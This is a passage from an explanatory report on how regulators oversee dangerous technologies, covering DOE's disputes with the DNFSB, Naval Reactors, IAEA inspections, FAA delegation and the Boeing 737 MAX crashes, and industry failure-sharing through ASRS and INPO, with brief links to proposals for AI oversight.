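DOE accepted the recommendation. It set qualification standards for staff who oversee dangerous work, and Congress let it hire some specialists outside the usual civil service rules. DOE later set up a permanent panel of senior officials to track technical skills. These reforms made it easier to see who was qualified, but DOE still had to replace people as they left. In 2026, the board noted that DOE often struggled to keep enough experts in preventing accidental chain reactions.

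DOE has recently lost many of its own staff. NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in little more than a year, while its workload was the highest since the Cold War (Defense Daily, *GAO*, 2026). At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, the number of federal employees fell from 305 to 209. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, reports that GAO found 29 engineers and scientists among those who left. The drop at Hanford is about 31%, so the headline's 37% may use a different starting figure. Some Hanford project directors need up to ten years to qualify fully, so DOE can't replace them quickly.

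### Who decides what the board may see?

In May 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. DOE also claimed the right to decide which information the board needed, and its officials defended the order at a public hearing. In response, Congress changed the law to limit the energy secretary's power to refuse access. DOE replaced the order and signed an agreement with the board in 2022.

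The dispute returned in March 2026, when two senior DOE officials told field offices not to give the board draft safety standards. Staff were also to ask headquarters before sharing anything they thought might be outside the board's authority. The officials argued that the board only advises, that Congress had limited it to standards already in force and excluded weapons safety, and that the energy secretary must protect confidential advice within government.

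DNFSB (2026) replied that the law gives the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The section that excludes weapon safety from the board's remit also entitles it to any weapon information it needs to do its job. The 2020 amendment forbids the board to publish certain confidential deliberations, a ban that would make little sense if the board could not see them. The board probably has the better legal argument, especially since Congress rejected nearly the same opposing position in 2020. However, the law lets the secretary refuse access to anyone who lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information.

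The board won the argument, but NNSA still denies it some access. In July 2025, the board had no refusals to report to Congress (DNFSB, 2025). A year later, it listed eight and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). NNSA had stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular safety call and had blacked out parts of reports from Nevada. It also paused the board's review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA stopped providing the 33 documents the board's staff had requested while it considered whether the review was within the board's powers.

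The public also sees less, because in July 2026 the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE on checks for sensitive information (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). It has since released at least one. In October 2026, radioactive residue caught fire inside a sealed work box at Savannah River, and the extinguisher failed to put it out. The board found, in a one-page report, that workers had been using far more material than in earlier runs (La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab on former nuclear weapons site*).

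By then, the board had only one member. It last had all five members in 2017, and in January 2025 it fell below the three it needs to vote on a recommendation. Its acting chairman left that October when his term ended. The remaining member, Patricia Lee, can serve until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She has a doctorate in nuclear engineering and health physics and spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River's laboratory. She knows the weapons complex well, but gained much of that knowledge while working in it.

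DOE officials told GAO that the board's vacancies didn't affect their daily dealings with it. But in its 2026 letter, the board wrote that some DOE officials had cited the vacancies as a reason for not answering its requests. Staffing is much less of a problem. The board had 106 staff in October 2025 and about 300 applications for two resident inspector jobs (Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 39*). It can evidently still recruit experts, but they can't review documents that DOE doesn't provide.

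### Naval Reactors

The US Navy has taken almost the opposite approach to the reactors in its submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the first nuclear submarine, built Naval Reactors, an office that belongs to both the Navy and DOE. It oversees each reactor's design, operation and disposal, as well as the training of its crew, so it is clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. The director is a four-star admiral who normally serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in one post.

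The office trains its own engineers and expects them to understand a contractor's work well enough to challenge it. It keeps representatives at shipyards and laboratories who report directly to headquarters. The director interviews officers who want to join the nuclear programme, a practice Rickover began.

Navy examiners also test crews at sea. Over about three days, they typically go through the ship's records, set a written test, simulate emergencies and question the crew. A former commanding officer usually leads the examining board, which includes three engineers who have run a ship's reactor. They know what a crew might try to hide because they have done the same job.

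The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. This is strong evidence that an organisation can be competent without an outside regulator, but Naval Reactors has the unusual advantages of steady funding, one main customer and people under military discipline. It both runs the programme and judges its safety, a combination that Japan abandoned after Fukushima. The DNFSB has no authority over it, although the NRC and its advisory committee have reviewed some naval reactor designs. Even a demanding organisation can misjudge how much its people know. In 2014, the Navy discovered that dozens of sailors at its reactor training site in South Carolina had been cheating on qualification exams.

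### International inspectors

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors usually join with a technical degree and experience in the nuclear field. The agency teaches them to check records of nuclear material, measure uranium and plutonium, and use seals and cameras to monitor stored material. Trainees practise at nuclear sites that governments make available.

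The IAEA borrows much of its expertise. Governments lend it specialists and pay their salaries, and outside laboratories analyse many of its samples. Los Alamos has taught IAEA inspectors to measure nuclear material since the 1980s. This gives the agency access to skills it could never afford to keep, but the lenders have their own interests in what it finds. A government can also refuse a particular inspector.

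Trained inspectors can miss a weapons programme when a government decides where they may look, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the fuel at its declared reactors and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. It had also separated a few grams of plutonium without telling them. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look and had never used this power to search for a hidden programme.

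After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider rights, and governments gave them intelligence. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge pieces of equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb, but few experts expected a country to try such an old, inefficient method. Jay Davis, a physicist from Livermore who had joined the inspectors, knew enough about particle accelerators to help identify what Iraq had built.

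In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory look for uranium or plutonium particles, which can reveal undeclared work. Countries can choose whether to sign the protocol. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency similar to the IAEA that could eventually inspect data centres.

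## What happens when an aviation regulator relies on the manufacturer's engineers?

While the IAEA borrows experts from governments, the FAA borrows them from the companies it regulates and lets them decide on its behalf whether parts of a new aircraft meet the rules. This arrangement, called delegation, helped produce some of the safest airliners ever built. It also left the FAA knowing very little about the software that crashed two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

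### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and getting one for a large aircraft typically takes about five years. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The company and the FAA first agree which rules apply. A completely new design has to meet the latest rules, but a new version of an old design can follow older rules for the parts that haven't changed, and sometimes for changed parts if meeting the latest rules would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, so the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules from several decades. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a system that ranks pilot warnings by urgency, though such systems have been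 common in new types of airliner since 1982.

The company then writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part meets each rule, for example with a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight. If the design or the method is unusual, the FAA can open an issue paper, which is a formal record of the negotiation. Both sides must close the issue paper before the FAA grants the certificate.

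Engineers also list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the company must develop any software involved. The software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart. It has five levels, and the fifth, for software that can't affect safety, has no requirements.

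| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable frequency, per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D | 26 |

DO-178C mainly requires traceability. A reviewer should be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, or trace a line of code back to the reason it is there. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of documentation as a model for AI developers because it lets authorities audit the work. The paper argues that such documentation has helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable.

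Late in the process, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a separate FAA board decides what training airline pilots will need. The company has to show that the design meets every rule, and the FAA has to find that it does, but a company employee often makes that finding for the FAA.

### How delegation works

US law allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and approval to qualified private individuals. For decades, the FAA mostly appointed engineers individually. The manufacturer usually paid them, but the FAA chose them, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers, who could learn whose judgement to trust.

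In 2005, the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was fully in place by 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company, and the company picks the unit's members. At Boeing, a member with a concern first had to try to resolve it within the unit. Members could contact FAA engineers to clarify an accepted way of meeting a rule, but then had to summarise the conversation for the unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes these procedures. The reviewers thought these steps might stop concerns from reaching the FAA.

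Regulators have good reasons to delegate. No agency could employ experts in all the specialised technology in an airliner, and the people who know a part best usually work for the company that makes it. Most other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. The FAA said it aimed to delegate familiar, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on what was new or dangerous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, includes FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. It also acknowledges that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

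Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, since Boeing's total probably includes people who weren't engineers, and other FAA offices also worked on the MAX. But the 24 engineers had to audit Boeing's unit and also check the work the FAA had kept for itself. They covered five families of airliner, with two technical staff assigned to each, and only six of the 24 were senior engineers.

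### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

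Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. During test flights, the company found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version. At low speed, the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with about 0.6 degrees in the original design.

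MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea. On the same aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand. Boeing's engineering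 simulator would not have revealed this, because its hand wheel didn't reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel in the real aircraft.

The software worked as Boeing had specified, so DO-178C was little help. MCAS acted only if the measured angle was high, the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was off. At the strictest level of DO-178C, testers would have to show that each of these three conditions could independently change the result. Four tests would be enough, one with all three conditions met and three with a different condition unmet each time. MCAS could pass all four and still crash the aircraft, since none of them would check whether the measured angle was correct. An auditor can use thorough documentation to check that software matches its requirements, but someone still has to judge whether the requirements make sense.

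### The four-second assumption

Boeing graded a false activation of MCAS as hazardous at worst, not catastrophic. A catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because under the FAA's safety guidance no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The lower grade depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would need one second to notice the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which pilots should be able to correct. But the final version could move it the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an earlier version and judged the result "catastrophic".

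The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure. The three-second part dated from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots much more closely. The FAA's own research had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and deal with a malfunction. A NASA study had found that airline pilots were also slower than the guidance assumed, even when they expected something to go wrong. As at Davis-Besse, part of the regulator had the relevant knowledge, but the regulator hadn't changed the rule that others were applying.

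The regulator should also have questioned Boeing's probability calculation. A hazardous failure has to be rarer than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the part of its flying range where the failure was hazardous, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than one in 10,000. The review team thought this misused the one in 1,000 figure, which was meant for choosing test flights. An official with the second level of competence (questioning) could have challenged the calculation without a laboratory or a simulator.

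### What the FAA's engineers knew

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It wanted pilots of earlier 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees decided in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

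The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing had briefed some FAA staff. But Boeing had written many of its certification documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Some never mentioned that Boeing had extended the system to low speeds. Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of the hazard analysis and kept the detailed assumptions in internal papers. The summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

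In March 2016, hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Some Boeing delegates knew enough to raise concerns about the MCAS faults that later caused the crashes. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activations and the effect of false sensor readings. Boeing didn't deal with these concerns properly, and the committee found that the delegate in 2016 hadn't told the FAA. FAA rules didn't always require delegates to pass on such concerns, and delegates may also have been afraid to. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the delegates who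 responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or 32%. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the starting share at about 40% of the certification plans, probably because the counting method differed. The FAA at first kept the safety documents that covered MCAS, but later delegated those too.

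The review team believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have opened an issue paper about this new use of the stabiliser. The team thought that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This is plausible, but the team already knew how the aircraft had crashed, whereas FAA engineers would have been looking for one dangerous assumption in thousands of pages.

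### Knowledge, independence or power?

The FAA's main problem with the MAX before the crashes was a lack of knowledge. Boeing withheld some important information and scattered the rest, but the FAA was also poorly equipped to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had little experience of key parts of the MAX, and that the FAA had very few experts on how people interact with machines. With only a summary of Boeing's analysis, FAA engineers could barely work at the first level of competence, reading the evidence. The review team thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed involved and supervised it well.

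The FAA's independence was also weak. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of the staff who certify aircraft believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The committee called this regulatory capture. The survey supports the committee on this point, although the committee's report is partisan and a panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded a few months earlier that the certification system was effective.

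The FAA had the legal power to keep any task for itself or refuse to certify the aircraft, but it was reluctant to use this power. In 2015, it settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing for an initial $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. By comparison, Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for the FAA's response to the first crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that MCAS, left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after that estimate. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

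### Reform and the door-plug accident

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

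The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical new design features. It must also approve each new member of an ODA unit, and a company supervisor who interferes with a member's work can be fined. Congress authorised money to hire engineers and specialists in software and human behaviour. These measures address what went wrong on the MAX, though officials still have to recognise which features are critical.

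The act also created a panel of experts to examine safety culture at companies with ODAs. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions about pay.

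By then, another accident had raised doubts about the FAA's oversight. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting four bolts. Nobody recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check it.

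The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct a repeated problem with its records of removed parts. Because the fault arose in the factory, this accident is weak evidence of whether the 2020 act improved the review of new designs. But the FAA had again relied too much on documents. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, admitted to senators in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had focused on paperwork audits instead of inspections. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production of the MAX to 38 a month.

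The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing after all of this. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it returned part of that authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. It also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, and in October 2025 it raised the MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

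### Can a regulator ever check an airliner for itself?

The sociologist John Downer thinks no regulator could verify an airliner directly, however many engineers it had. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), he argued that the FAA instead judges the people who build the aircraft.

His argument begins with the reliability the rules require. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, testers would need about three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that long, while a real test programme lasts a few thousand hours. Engineers therefore have to rely on calculations and laboratory tests, and judge how well these represent real flight. When they fire dead birds into a running engine, for example, they have to decide which birds to use, how many and how fast. The engine's designers are usually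 best able to make these judgements. A less experienced outsider can more easily assess whether the designers are competent and honest than whether their judgements are right.

But trust in engineers alone can't establish that a failure is as rare as one in a billion hours. In later work, including *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer attributes the safety of airliners to their long service records. Manufacturers change designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators learn from the failures, including minor ones that crews and airlines report. Engineers can be confident about a new aircraft because it closely resembles older ones. Reactors are much less suited to this approach, since the world has only a few hundred, built to many different designs.

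Downer's statistical point is hard to dispute, but it does not excuse the FAA's ignorance of MCAS. Engineers can find a particular flaw in a system without proving that it will fail less than once in a billion hours. In 2015, a Boeing delegate asked what would happen if one sensor failed, a question that did not require 340 years of tests. An FAA engineer with the same information could have asked the same question, and would have been in a better position to insist on an answer.

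A service record also helps only if the new design is similar to the old one, which is a technical question. The 737 had flown for half a century, but not with MCAS. Boeing had used a system of the same name on a military tanker based on the 767, and reused some of its data and assumptions for the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX version was different enough that Boeing should have presented it to the FAA as new. Boeing called it a small addition, and the FAA didn't know enough to disagree.

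A regulator that judges engineers instead of machines still needs expertise. FAA staff interviewed members of Boeing's unit and formally recorded a problem with undue pressure, so the agency had evidence that it shouldn't simply trust the unit's findings. The review does not date those interviews, so it isn't clear whether the FAA could have acted on them before it certified the MAX. But supervisors who spend their time on paperwork are unlikely to learn which delegates are reliable or which have stopped raising objections.

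If Downer is right, a regulator that delegates needs fewer people to repeat every calculation and more who can recognise when a design has departed from what experience supports. These people also need to know the company's engineers well enough to hear their doubts. This work mostly requires the second level of competence, but it needs senior staff, because new graduates have seen too few designs to know what is unusual. The FAA had six senior engineers in its Boeing office, and they also had to train the junior ones.

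## Why do rival airlines and nuclear operators tell each other about their failures?

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew flying into Dulles airport, near Washington, descended to 1,800 feet while still over hills about 25 nautical miles away. A controller had told them they were "cleared for the approach", which the captain took as permission to descend to the altitude for the last stage. He overlooked a higher minimum on his chart, and the crew realised the mistake only after landing. That January, United had started an anonymous reporting programme and promised not to punish pilots for what they reported. The crew therefore told the company, and United warned all its pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

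After the near miss, United's staff contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would handle the approach more carefully. They also asked several other United pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly, so the company decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. United had no generally accepted way to warn other airlines quickly, according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). In its 1975 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures near airports. Witnesses told the board that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.

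The nuclear industry missed a similar warning three years later. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where inspectors later missed the corroded reactor lid. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they interfered with the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the fuel would quite possibly have been damaged. The company and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

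On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, the leak went on for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

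President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* lists several people who had seen the danger, including an NRC official and an engineer at another power company. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before, and the manufacturer hadn't told its customers. One of its senior engineers had asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident. The commission thought acting on his warning could have prevented it.

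But a warning might not have reached the right people at Three Mile Island even if somebody had sent it. The Kemeny Commission found that the reports the plant received from elsewhere were sorted by analysts who had no nuclear background and no instructions for sorting them. Summaries could take months to reach the training department and then go unread for months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

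### What airlines and manufacturers have to report

Regulations now require airlines to disclose much of what they tell each other. In the United States, they must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. They must also report listed mechanical faults to the FAA within 96 hours, and the FAA puts these reports in a public database. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred.

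If a fault makes a type of aircraft unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to fly it differently. The order applies to every US operator of that type, and other countries usually adopt it. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA used a directive to ground 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug. United then found loose bolts on several of its own planes, and it didn't need Alaska's cooperation to learn from the accident.

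The European Union goes further. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, controllers and others must report many kinds of safety event within 72 hours, including events that caused no harm. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities, and normally sends a preliminary analysis within 30 days and a final one within three months. The authorities put the reports in a shared European database. The regulation also stops employers from punishing staff for honest mistakes they report, though employers can still punish wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

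Compulsory reporting works best for failures that leave evidence, such as a cracked part. A pilot who misreads a chart and lands safely leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. Even when the law requires a report, the authorities will often learn of such a mistake only if the pilot is willing to describe it.

### Safe harbour for pilots

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975, five months after the TWA crash. Pilots who reported to the FAA would have been admitting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA had respected aviation researchers and no power to punish anybody. Under their agreement, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and grants the immunity, while NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports.

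The immunity is a safe harbour, which legally protects people from some penalties if they report a failure promptly and candidly. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report near misses. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

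By 1996, NASA had received more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, and according to NASA ASRS it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. But the reports give an uneven picture of aviation, since airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 that arrived in March 1996 and controllers sent only 83. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a danger is, because people report more when a problem is already in the news.

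Many airlines have their own reporting programmes. In a typical one, a committee from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report and usually chooses retraining over punishment. Airlines also collect data automatically from ordinary flights, which can reveal, for example, that crews often approach a particular runway too fast. Since 2007, many have pooled their reports and flight data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, handles the data. An airline can compare its rate of fast approaches with the average but can't look up a competitor's.

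Airlines worry that journalists or lawyers could obtain what they give to the government. In October 2026, the FAA completed an order that generally exempts information from the Freedom of Information Act if companies voluntarily share it through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. AVweb reports that the protection can last indefinitely and covers material such as safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records. The exclusions, such as possible crimes, falsification and reckless conduct, resemble those for pilots. The FAA may still publish the information in a form that doesn't identify anyone. NASA's system continues separately.

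The order will probably make companies more willing to talk. It will also make it harder for outsiders to discover that the FAA has ignored a warning.

### How much safer did sharing make flying?

The best-known figure comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed in the late 1990s. CAST aimed to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% in ten years, and it claims a cut of 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" as well as CAST.

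CAST's members studied past accidents, ranked the causes and agreed on remedies, many of which they adopted before any rule required them to. One remedy was a warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, which would help prevent crashes like TWA 514's. Most of this work relied on accident reports that were already public. ASIAS began only in 2007, near the end of the period, so pooling confidential data can account for very little of the 83%. CAST may have helped mainly by getting rivals to agree on which dangers to tackle first. Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that a few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably.

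Public accident reports are also a way to share failures, and they depend on companies' cooperation. The NTSB makes the airline, the manufacturer and the unions "parties" to an investigation. The parties supply engineers who know the aircraft, but can't send lawyers or insurers. The FAA is always a party too, although the NTSB may criticise it. The parties help to establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board votes on the cause. Courts can't admit the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to dispute its wording.

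Manufacturers' help is useful to investigators because few outsiders could reconstruct what a flight computer did in its last seconds. Helping also gives the manufacturer an early view of evidence that may be used against it. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug investigation because a Boeing executive had discussed the investigation with journalists. The investigation continued without much trouble, which suggests the NTSB had enough expertise by then to manage without Boeing's full participation.

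### From event reports to INPO

US nuclear plants also have to report some failures. If an event is serious enough, the operator telephones the NRC within hours and sends a written licensee event report within 60 days. The report describes what failed, why, and what the operator will do about it. The NRC publishes these reports, so other plants can read them. Operators also report some conditions that did no damage, such as a safety system that wouldn't have worked if needed. But they don't have to report an unexplained leak below the permitted limit, like the one that corroded the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse.

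Requiring operators to report failures doesn't guarantee useful reports. Three Mile Island was already sending event reports to the NRC before 1979, but the Kemeny Commission found repeated omissions and poor explanations in them. The commission recommended that the industry set its own standards and inspect itself, and that someone systematically analyse operating experience at all nuclear plants and quickly send the results to everyone affected.

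The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every US company that operates a power reactor belongs to it, and the industry pays for it.

INPO's analysts read event reports and decide which ones matter to other plants. They send operators recommendations for the most important ones, and INPO's inspectors later check what each plant did about them. This system would have made it much harder for a training department to leave a warning unread.

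About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many of them are engineers and operators on loan from other companies. The team watches crews at work and compares them with the best plants in the industry rather than the legal minimum. The borrowed staff can often tell when somebody is following a procedure only because visitors are present, since they do the same job themselves. They also take ideas back to their own plants, so the inspection spreads knowledge even if the team finds nothing seriously wrong. The political scientist David Victor has proposed a similar body for AI developers.

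INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 4 and doesn't publish the scores. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who interviewed many people in the industry for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's scores. A bad score embarrassed executives in front of people whose respect they wanted. It was also expensive, because the companies' mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, takes the scores into account when it sets premiums.

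Secrecy makes operators more candid with INPO's inspectors, but it prevents people who live near a plant from learning its score. The campaign group Critical Mass sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information that a company had volunteered and wouldn't normally make public. The judges accepted that companies would stop volunteering information if the public could read it, which is much the same argument the FAA made for its 2026 order.

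### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known attempt to discipline a member was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, an INPO study in December 1985 concluded that the plant's performance was still declining. It listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the company's chairman that standards there were "unacceptably low".

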